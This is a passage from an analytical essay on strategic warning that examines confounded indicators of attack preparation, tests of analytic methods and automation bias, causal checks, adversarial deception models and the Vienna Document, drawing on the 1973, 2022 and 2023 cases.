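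An analyst who made this error would stay alarmed by a build-up after learning that it was an exercise. The analysts in the cases of surprise did the opposite. In October 2023, the previous year's precedent was enough for Shin Bet officers to call the SIM cards "not unusual". Several things could explain the contrast. The officers already thought an attack very unlikely, whereas the students had no strong opinion about the writer. The officers had also seen many harmless SIM activations. And the histories rarely include analysts who discounted too little and raised a needless alarm.

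A direct experiment would give analysts the same build-up and vary what they know about exercises. Probabilities like those in the worked example would give the right answers. The experimenter would also have to state how often the adversary uses exercises as cover. Without this, the test could not distinguish good judgement from bad, because discounting a build-up because of an exercise is a mistake if the adversary often uses exercises this way.

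### Trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysts the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that should help with ambiguous signs. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst sets out every reasonable explanation and the evidence in a grid, and marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation. An item that fits all the explanations equally well does not help to choose between them, so it gets little attention. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

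In the worked example, a build-up during a known exercise would be very weak evidence of attack preparation, because it is only 1.2 times as probable with preparation as without. A confirmed delivery of blood would be strong evidence. Analysts who answer Heuer's question about each item are in effect estimating its likelihood ratio in words.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has gaps that matter for confounded indicators. It does not account for how probable each explanation was to begin with, so an analyst may favour an unlikely one because little contradicts it. It also works best when only one explanation can be true. "Exercise" and "attack preparation" can both be true, as they were at the Suez Canal in 1973, and an analyst who puts them in separate columns will treat proof of the exercise as evidence against the attack. The grid also does not show when several pieces of evidence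 have a common cause.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested ACH with fifty British intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Some had just been trained in ACH and used it on the task. The others, from the same cohort, had no such training and worked as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given the person's characteristics and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave the correct probabilities, so the researchers could measure each analyst's error exactly.

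The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Both groups gave probabilities that did not fit together, for example by assigning the parts of a category more probability than the whole. Two statistical corrections helped far more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

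In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel examined the written work of fifty analysts on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts were randomly assigned to use the method (ACH) or not. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

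The two papers cover at most a hundred analysts. A trial with 25 people in each group is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, so a modest benefit from ACH could have gone unnoticed. The analysts had also been trained only recently, and practice might help. Still, neither paper gives any reason to think the method improves probability estimates, though agencies had taught it for years on the assumption that it does.

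The tribe task differed from a border crisis in three ways. Each person belonged to only one tribe, the task supplied figures that a real analyst has to guess, and nobody was trying to pass as a member of another tribe. The trial therefore tested how people combine evidence, but not the parts of warning that confounding makes difficult.

Averaging also depends on analysts making different mistakes. If half the estimates are too high and half too low, the errors cancel. In October 1973 the American agencies and the Israelis misread Egypt's exercise in the same way, so averaging their estimates would not have corrected the mistake.

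### Reliance on machine advice

Analysts increasingly get their first alert from software. Psychologists worry that people tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking (*automation bias*) or distrust the machine even when it does better than a person (*algorithm aversion*).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias and algorithm aversion in a national-security setting. Their preregistered experiment asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some participants received suggestions from a human or an AI aid that the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

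People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their competence. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the aid was described also affected reliance.

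The large, international sample makes the curve more credible than one drawn from students at a single university. But the participants were members of the public doing a short survey task, whereas intelligence analysts are trained to doubt sources and are held accountable for their mistakes. An introductory AI course might still move analysts from the cautious end of the curve to the middle, where people trust AI too readily, so training that stopped there could make matters worse.

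Aircraft identification also differs from warning in what the user can check. A second look at the picture may settle which side an aircraft belongs to. But a build-up is there whether or not an attack is coming, so an analyst who checks the image will find that the software was right about the vehicles and may then trust it about the danger as well. Checking the alert against the exercise calendar would help more, unless the software has already used the calendar, in which case the analyst would discount the same exercise twice.

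Analysts' long experience with alerts may matter more than anything a short survey can measure. Because nearly all build-ups are harmless, analysts who learn from experience will soon see that dismissing every alert is nearly always correct. They could then appear to show algorithm aversion while responding quite accurately to the alerts they have received so far. An experiment on this would need hundreds of trials per participant, a very rare event, and scoring that treats missing the event as far worse than a false alarm.

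## Proposed causal checks and how far they have been tested

Training analysts in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did not make their probabilities more accurate, and software trained to ignore shortcuts seldom beat ordinary software. Warning systems could also include explicit *causal checks*, which test whether an indicator reflects attack preparation or something else. Many of these checks need only records that analysts already hold, but others require a model of the adversary or an answer from the adversary itself.

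### Identification before estimation

Stephen Elin sets out such an approach in *The mathematical machinery of causal inference* (*Intelligence and National Security*, 2025). Elin argues that analysts often rely on recognising patterns, which an adversary can engineer. Elin therefore wants them first to draw a causal graph, then to test what it implies, and then to decide whether the available data can answer their question. This third step is identification, which Elin calls "the gate to credible claims", and analysts estimate the answer only after it.

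Analysts can test some implications of a causal graph using only data from quiet periods. Suppose an analyst's graph has no arrow from political tension to exercises, because the neighbouring army seems to follow an annual training calendar. Exercises should then be as common in tense months as in calm ones. In the worked example, an exercise takes place in 15% of months, so twelve tense months should contain about two. If the records show six, the analyst should add the arrow, because that many would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. The arrow for cover exercises matters more, but testing it would require records of many attacks.

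When past records cannot answer a question, analysts need what Elin calls leverage. One source is an *instrument*, something that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. Public holidays are a poor instrument for testing whether high readiness prevents attacks. Armies send soldiers home on holidays for reasons unrelated to the danger, but an attacker may wait for a holiday to strike. Israel's enemies attacked on holidays in both 1973 and 2023. Because such an attacker might otherwise have struck on another day, comparing holidays with other days would show that low readiness draws attacks towards holidays, but not that high readiness would have prevented a war.

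Separating identification from estimation also makes errors easier to find. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a test of causal analysis on real datasets, scores the two separately. With a single score, a model that chose the right research design but made a coding error would do no better than one that misunderstood the problem. An agency that gave this work to AI models would need to know which had happened, because fixing the code would not correct a wrong design.

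Elin's gate is too strict for some warning questions. Analysts can estimate the probability of an attack from an observed build-up and past records, as long as conditions stay the same. Withholding that forecast because some causal effect was not identifiable would discard useful information. The case for the gate is much stronger when an official asks whether mobilising will prevent the attack, or when the adversary may have changed its behaviour to mislead the defender.

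Elin applies the sequence to operational cases, which can teach analysts how to use it. A trial comparing analysts who used the sequence with analysts who did not would be better evidence that it improves warning.

### Checks on existing records

In the worked example, a build-up near the border raises the chance of attack preparation to 1.4%. Suppose the army then requisitions thousands of civilian lorries. The analyst believes that armies do this in 60% of the months when they are preparing an attack and in 2% of other months, and that the build-up makes no difference to either figure. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the chance of attack preparation from 1.4% to about 30%. Causal checks can show whether the ratio of 30 is justified.

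The simplest check is to list the alternative causes of each indicator and what else each would produce, as Lemmer did for an unusually busy airfield. An army that requisitions lorries might need them for flood relief, a mobilisation exercise or a threat meant to win concessions. Lorries for flood relief would go to the flooded provinces. Lorries for an exercise would probably go back to their owners within a few weeks, but that is too late for someone who must decide tonight. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses begins with a similar list, but its trials did not test whether analysts could think of the right explanation themselves, which is their main difficulty.

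The analyst should then compare this build-up with past exercises of the same season and size, because a small winter drill does not show how often a large autumn exercise needs extra lorries. But close matching leaves few cases. Suppose none of the 60 exercises on record involved requisitioned lorries. The true rate could still be nearly 5%, since a rate that high would produce no requisitions in 60 exercises about one time in twenty. If only 12 of the 60 match the season and size of the present build-up, the true rate could be as high as 22%. The likelihood ratio might then be only 2.7, and the chance of attack preparation about 4% instead of 30%. To be equally sure that the rate is no higher than 2%, the analyst would need about 150 comparable exercises without a single requisition.

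Matching works worst against deliberate imitation. An attacker who copies last year's exercise will pass any comparison based on the copied features. Egypt's 1973 exercise resembled its earlier ones, and Shin Bet officers in 2023 found about as many activated SIM cards as in the previous October. The comparison should include features that an attacker has little reason to copy or could copy only at great expense.

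A *negative control* is something that should not change if the explanation is right. Epidemiologists have used such controls on real data. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that older Americans who had received a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who had not. The difference was even larger before the season began, when the vaccine could not yet have helped. Healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated, which made the vaccine look more effective than it was.

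In October 1973, Israeli analysts could have used the Soviet evacuation of advisers' families from Egypt and Syria as a negative control, because an Egyptian exercise alone would have given the Soviet Union no reason to fly them out. In 2023, the quiet at the Gaza fence on the last Friday before the attack was similarly hard to explain if the SIM cards were part of a routine test. A negative control can also expose faulty measurement. If software counts more vehicles than usual at a garrison and also at every supermarket in the same satellite image, the image or the software has probably changed.

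Analysts would have to choose the negative controls before a crisis, because someone looking back can always find a sign that did not fit. They would also need to keep the list short, because if each of 20 controls gave a false signal 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 64% of harmless cases. There seems to be no published trial of negative controls in warning of attack.

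Another check is whether a link holds across periods and regions. The experiments on training methods showed how hard it is to find a whole rule that holds everywhere, but analysts can make the task easier by testing its parts separately. For example, they can use data from ten peaceful borders to test whether armies requisition lorries for exercises about equally often everywhere, though not to estimate how often requisitions precede war. If one army requisitions lorries for exercises every autumn because it owns few, the 2% figure does not apply to it.

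An unmeasured confounder may remain even after these checks. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 against the suggestion that some inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Since smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer, a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

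Modern versions add the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome. Suppose attacks followed 5 of 100 crises in which the defender mobilised and 15 of 100 in which it did not, so that the risk was three times as high without mobilisation. If a hidden factor is *a* times as common in the crises without mobilisation, and multiplies the risk of attack by *b*, it can account for a ratio of at most

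ab / (a + b − 1)

The factor could account for the whole threefold difference if it were four times as common in those crises and multiplied the risk by nine, or if it were about 5.4 times as common and multiplied the risk by about 5.4.

Whether 5.4 is large depends on the subject. Danger is the obvious confounder, but it would make mobilisation look less useful than it is, as in the earlier example of 200 crises. Concealment would make mobilisation look more useful, because well-hidden preparations do not prompt it and a government that takes great trouble to hide its preparations is much more likely to attack. Concealment could easily produce the whole difference, so the record would not show that mobilising had prevented anything.

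Researchers have applied causal methods to real data on conflict, but seldom with every proposed check. Vonk used records from 294 municipalities in Iraq to trace how soil moisture and other environmental conditions might lead to conflict through farming and population. The analysis allowed for neighbouring municipalities influencing one another, but it assumed that no important confounder was missing. Vonk recommends testing the results against unmeasured confounders, such as hostility between groups and how they share power. The study concerns slow causes of violence and does not test whether anyone can recognise an imminent attack.

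### When the adversary can fake or suppress the sign

Faking a requisition of lorries is expensive, and an army that attacks without the lorries may have trouble with supply. An adversary may still choose to do either. The table gives the analyst's correct estimate after a build-up in four situations.

| Adversary's behaviour | Lorries requisitioned before attacks | Lorries requisitioned at other times | Chance of attack preparation if requisitioned | Chance if not |
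|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 60% | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Suppresses half of the requisitions before attacks | 30% | 2% | 18% | 1.0% |
| Requisitions no more often than in peacetime | 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Often requisitions as a threat | 60% | 20% | 4% | 0.7% |

Suppression leads an analyst who still uses the original figures to underestimate the risk, while faking leads to an overestimate. If an adversary that hides its requisitions shows no lorries, the analyst will estimate 0.6% when the right answer may be 1.4%. The estimate will be 30% when the right answer is 4% if the adversary requisitions lorries as a threat. The analyst cannot tell from past records which row applies if the adversary has only just changed its behaviour.

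The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent once the analyst knows whether an attack is in preparation. This could be wrong even without deception, because large exercises might bring both a build-up and a need for lorries. If armies requisition lorries in one in ten of the exercises large enough to look like a build-up, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 6, and the chance of attack preparation is about 8%.

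### Models that include an adapting opponent

*Adversarial risk analysis* is a way of estimating which row of such a table an adversary will choose. The defender considers an action, assigns probabilities to what the adversary wants and can do, and works out the adversary's best response for each possibility. This gives a probability for each response. Ramiah and colleagues combined this method with causal graphs.

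Suppose the defender in the worked example is considering publishing satellite images of every requisition. The other army might then do without the lorries. It values surprise at 4 units, and the defender thinks its loss from doing without lorries is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. The army would do without them if that loss was below 4 units, which has a probability of 40%. Requisitions would then appear before 36% of attacks instead of 60%, and seeing one would raise the chance of attack preparation to 20% instead of 30%. The defender can weigh this weaker warning against the benefit of publishing the images.

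The causal graph limits how much the defender has to guess. Ramiah and colleagues assume that an action changes only a few parts of the graph. In this example, only the arrow from attack preparation to lorries changes, so the defender need not reconsider the frequency of floods or exercises. They also assume that the adversary reasons with the same graph as the defender.

This second assumption would have failed in 1973, because Egypt did not share Israel's belief that an Egyptian attack had to begin with bombing. Israeli analysts modeling Egypt's best response would have attributed their own theory to Egyptian generals and found false support for their view that Egypt was not ready to attack.

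*A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries* applies adversarial risk analysis to plots in which an adversary must complete preparatory phases to reach its objective. The adversary can disguise these phases but cannot skip them. It is difficult, however, to know which phases are necessary. Southern Command's officers, for example, thought that Hamas fighters had to go into tunnels before a raid.

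Both papers illustrate the approach with decision analyses, which show how to do the calculations but are not evidence that a real adversary would respond as the model predicts.

Vonk's thesis, which combines causal graphs with game theory, shows why observing and intervening give different answers in a contest. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and sends either an explicit or a vague threat of retaliation. The attacker loses 1,000 points by attacking a strong defender, gains 1 by attacking a weak one, and loses 1 by holding back. The defender gains 1 point if not attacked, gets 0 if attacked while strong, and loses 1 if attacked while weak.

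The game has eight equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In one of them, strong defenders send explicit threats, weak ones send vague threats, and the attacker attacks only the weak. Strength causes both the explicit threats and the peace, so peace follows every explicit threat in the records, and defenders who send one always score 1. But if allies force every defender to send explicit threats, the average score is 0, because the attacker still attacks weak defenders. Vonk calculates the effect of this rule with the attacker's strategy held fixed. Letting players change strategy after they learn of the rule requires a more elaborate model.

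Vonk also modelled cyber attacks on power plants, ports and other essential services. Seven analysts, some of them junior, adjusted published estimates of what five countermeasures would cost, how well they would deter an attack and how much damage they would prevent. Vonk then drew 1,000 scenarios from the resulting probability distributions.

Modelling the adversary as a player changed the recommended countermeasure. When the adversary responded with fixed probabilities, barring its companies from the market was most often the best choice. When it chose its own best response, the defender shared intelligence with allies in 712 of 1,000 scenarios and restricted the market in only 110. Attacks took place in 19 of the 1,000.

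The second result assumes that the defender knows the attacker's costs and benefits and can therefore choose the cheapest measure that will deter an attack. Real defenders seldom have that knowledge. The 1,000 scenarios are also not independent evidence, since they all come from the same seven analysts and the literature those analysts started from. Vonk calls the scenarios semi-synthetic and acknowledges that secrecy limits the data, that researchers can rarely test such models against real interventions, and that the usual causal graphs cannot represent the feedback loops of an escalating crisis.

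*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues at Loyola Marymount University and the US Army Research Laboratory, models deception more directly. Each player can investigate a variable, change it, or falsify what other players see when they investigate it. In the paper's example, the party game Mafia, a player can claim to be the detective without becoming one. Similarly, Russia's announcement on 15 February 2022 that troops were going home changed what observers heard without moving the troops.

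The program searches through possible sequences of moves by both sides to find the best one. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of players and actions. Fritzen and colleagues present the method as a preliminary design and report no experiments.

### Inferring that someone is managing the evidence

A planner who manages what others see may leave traces in the data. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, describe a house where the weather and the heater both affect the room temperature. Nothing in the causal graph links the weather to the heater. If the records show the heater always on in bad weather and off in good weather, and the room always warm, either the graph is missing an arrow or somebody is watching the temperature and adjusting the heater.

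In a military version, the room temperature becomes whether a camera satellite can see a column of vehicles, which depends on cloud and on whether the column is moving. An army with no interest in concealment would move about as often under clear skies as under cloud. If radar satellites, which can see through cloud, show that an army's columns move only on cloudy days, someone may be timing the moves to hide them from the cameras.

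This method finds agents only if the graph is otherwise right. For example, armies might move on cloudy days to avoid the heat, or because the cloudy season is also the training season. Compagno and Zennaro point out that an agent may also be present when there is no unexpected link. They assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts before conditions change much. An army that misjudged when satellites could see it would leave a weaker pattern.

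They also propose a test of what an agent wants. Smoking gives pleasure and deposits tar in the lungs. People who smoke for pleasure would stop if smoking no longer gave pleasure, but would continue if it no longer deposited tar. Changing each effect in turn therefore shows which one the agent is pursuing. Compagno and Zennaro tested both ideas on simulated data from the two small examples.

In a border crisis, a causal check would mean granting or removing something the adversary might want and watching whether the build-up continued. In January 2022 the United States and NATO offered Russia talks on missile deployments and military exercises, and the build-up continued. But they had refused Russia's main demand, a bar on further NATO expansion, so Russia could have continued either because it still hoped for concessions or because it had decided on war. A cleaner test would have required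 conceding that demand, which nobody would do for the sake of an experiment.

### Asking the other side

The Vienna Document, an agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), gives governments a formal way to ask about alternative causes. The states adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, and must invite foreign observers to one with 13,000 or more. Some kinds of operation have lower thresholds, and there are separate thresholds for tanks and other heavy weapons.

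Reliable notice of exercises would be very useful in the worked example. A build-up with no exercise under way means a 15% chance of attack preparation. If the neighbour fails to announce one exercise in five, however, the chance after an unannounced build-up is only about 5%, because some unannounced build-ups are harmless exercises. Notice of an exercise is less reassuring, since the adversary may be using the exercise as cover. Observers can help by looking for things an exercise does not need, such as large stocks of blood.

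The agreement does not require a state to give advance notice of a snap exercise, which its own troops learn of only when it starts, and Russia has held many of these since 2013. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just under the threshold for inviting observers, but Western governments believed the real number was much higher.

A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must reply within 48 hours. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its forces near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea. Two days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had not answered and called for a meeting. Russia did not attend the OSCE meetings that followed, and it invaded on 24 February.

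Russia's silence was a weak indicator of attack, because Russia had also refused to take part when Ukraine used the same procedure during the build-up of April 2021. One refusal came before an invasion and the other before a withdrawal, so the record gives no reason to think a refusal is more likely before an attack. A full answer with access for observers might have been informative, since a government about to invade would have struggled to give one.

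Governments have used the Vienna Document in real crises for decades, so it has had more practical use than any of the models. But measuring how much it improves warning would require also studying the requests that received satisfactory answers and led to nothing, which attract much less attention than Ukraine's did.

### Probing for a reaction

A defender can also act and see how the adversary responds. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) illustrates this with two simulated agents in a corridor, one red and one blue, that always step in the same direction at the same moment. Either red copies blue or blue copies red, and watching them cannot show which. An experimenter can find out by forcing blue to the left and seeing whether red follows. The experimenter has to write down the competing explanations first, then choose an action for which they predict different results.

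In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios) for conflicts short of open war. The software was meant to use game theory and AI to find the actions that would reveal most about an adversary's intentions, and to refine its estimate as the adversary reacted. There seem to be no published results showing how well the software inferred a real adversary's intentions.

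A probe against an army differs from a push in a corridor because it can change the adversary's plans. Suppose that, in the worked example, a probe draws a strong reaction from 50% of armies preparing an attack and 10% of the others. A strong reaction would raise the chance that an army is preparing an attack from 1.4% to about 7%, so 14 out of 15 armies that reacted strongly would not be preparing one. No strong reaction would lower the chance to 0.8%. If each probe also carried a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war by accident, probing at every build-up over 100,000 months would start about 13 wars to investigate 183 real preparations.

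The Cold War gives some reason to take that risk seriously. In the early 1980s American aircraft repeatedly flew towards the Soviet border and turned back at the last moment, partly to see how Soviet defences would react. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. On 1 September that year Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Nobody can show that the earlier flights caused this, but Soviet officers had been criticised for letting the Navy aircraft through, which gave them reason to be less patient with the next intruder.

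Probes also contaminate the evidence, because an army alarmed by a probe may raise its readiness, which will then look like another indicator of attack. Smaller actions, such as a telephone call between defence ministers or a request to send an observer, are less likely to cause alarm, but an adversary can more easily ignore or manage them.

### Too few attacks to estimate anything

Critics can fairly object that no causal method will create more attacks to learn from. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, make it possible to put a number on the problem. They give a rule for ruling out an outcome after an action, with a guaranteed limit on how often the prediction will be wrong. For an attack after mobilisation, the defender computes

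F = Σ_z [(n_z + 1) / (N + 1)] × [(k_z + 1) / (m_z + 1)]

Here N is the number of past crises, n_z is how many were at danger level z, m_z is how many of those led to mobilisation, and k_z is how many of those m_z crises still ended in attack. The defender fixes an acceptable error rate in advance. If F is no higher than that rate, the defender can predict that no attack will follow mobilisation, and will be wrong at most that often.

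Suppose a record holds 100 serious crises and 100 mild ones. The defender mobilised in 80 of the serious crises and 20 of the mild ones, and no attack followed any of those 100 mobilisations. F is then 3%, so even with this perfect record the defender could promise an error rate of one in 30 but not one in 50. If analysts instead sort the crises into ten danger levels of 20 each, with mobilisation in half of each group, the finer comparison is fairer, but F rises to 9.5%, which weakens the guarantee.

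Vovk and Wang's proof covers only confounders that the analyst has measured. It allows the decision to mobilise to depend on earlier crises and mobilisations, but not on how those crises ended. Governments learn from those outcomes, and a defender caught by surprise once will mobilise more readily afterwards.

The shortage of attacks matters less for some checks than for others. An analyst needs no data from attacks to count how often armies requisition lorries during exercises, how often software misreads an image, or whether exercises cluster in tense months. Only the probability of seeing the indicator before an attack, 60% in the lorry example, depends on such data. Estimates of that half of the likelihood ratio will rest mostly on judgement about what an attack requires, supported by a few historical cases.

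### Disputed graphs, lost time and false confidence

Experts will also disagree about the graph. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe expert knowledge as central to causal inference, and the analysts who supply it may hold incompatible theories. For a build-up during an exercise, the worked example gave a chance of 0.24% under the graph without cover exercises and 1.4% under the graph with them. A team split evenly between the two graphs could report about 0.8%, but an official would learn more from both figures and the reason they differ. Vonk describes games in which each side assigns probabilities to several graphs and to the other side's beliefs about them, but warns that these games become difficult to solve.

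Writing the graph down at least makes disagreements visible. The analysts in the CIA's 1969 experiment who disagreed about the Soviet premier's visit to Peking would have had to draw different graphs, and the team could then have discussed the evidence for each.

Time is a more serious constraint. On 7 October 2023 Israeli commanders had about three and a half hours between the Shin Bet's alert and the attack, too little time to start debating a graph. Analysts would have to prepare the graphs, alternative causes and negative controls in quiet periods, as American analysts prepared their indicator lists. They could then check within minutes whether the Friday protests had taken place. A defender can also take simple precautions, such as waking the soldiers already on duty, before the checks are complete.

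*Analytic Abduction* (2026), which discusses cyber attacks, warns that committing too early to one causal explanation is exploitable, because a capable adversary can predict the explanation and arrange the evidence to fit it. Israeli officers committed early to the idea that the SIM cards were a drill. They would have avoided this by taking precautions while keeping two explanations open, although that approach requires officials to act before they have settled on what the enemy is doing.

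The most worrying objection is that causal checks will make weak judgements look rigorous. *Position* (2025), which calls for tougher synthetic experiments on causal methods, notes that real-world assumptions are "frequently violated or unfalsifiable". A proof of identification shows only what follows if those assumptions are true. In the lorry example, a warning officer might report a 30% chance of attack preparation with a causal graph attached. With only 12 comparable exercises on record, 4% would be almost as easy to defend. An official who sees only the 30% and the graph may trust that estimate more than an analyst's statement that the situation is worrying.

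Agencies could measure some of this before relying on the checks. An archive such as the one behind NATO's SINBAD project contains many build-ups that ended harmlessly. Two teams, one using the checks and one not, could assess the same build-ups with only the information available at the time, and researchers could count each team's false alarms. To test for missed attacks, the researchers would have to insert simulated ones, as IARPA's HAYSTAC programme inserts abnormal journeys. The designers of these attacks should know which checks the analysts are using, because a real attacker would try to find out.
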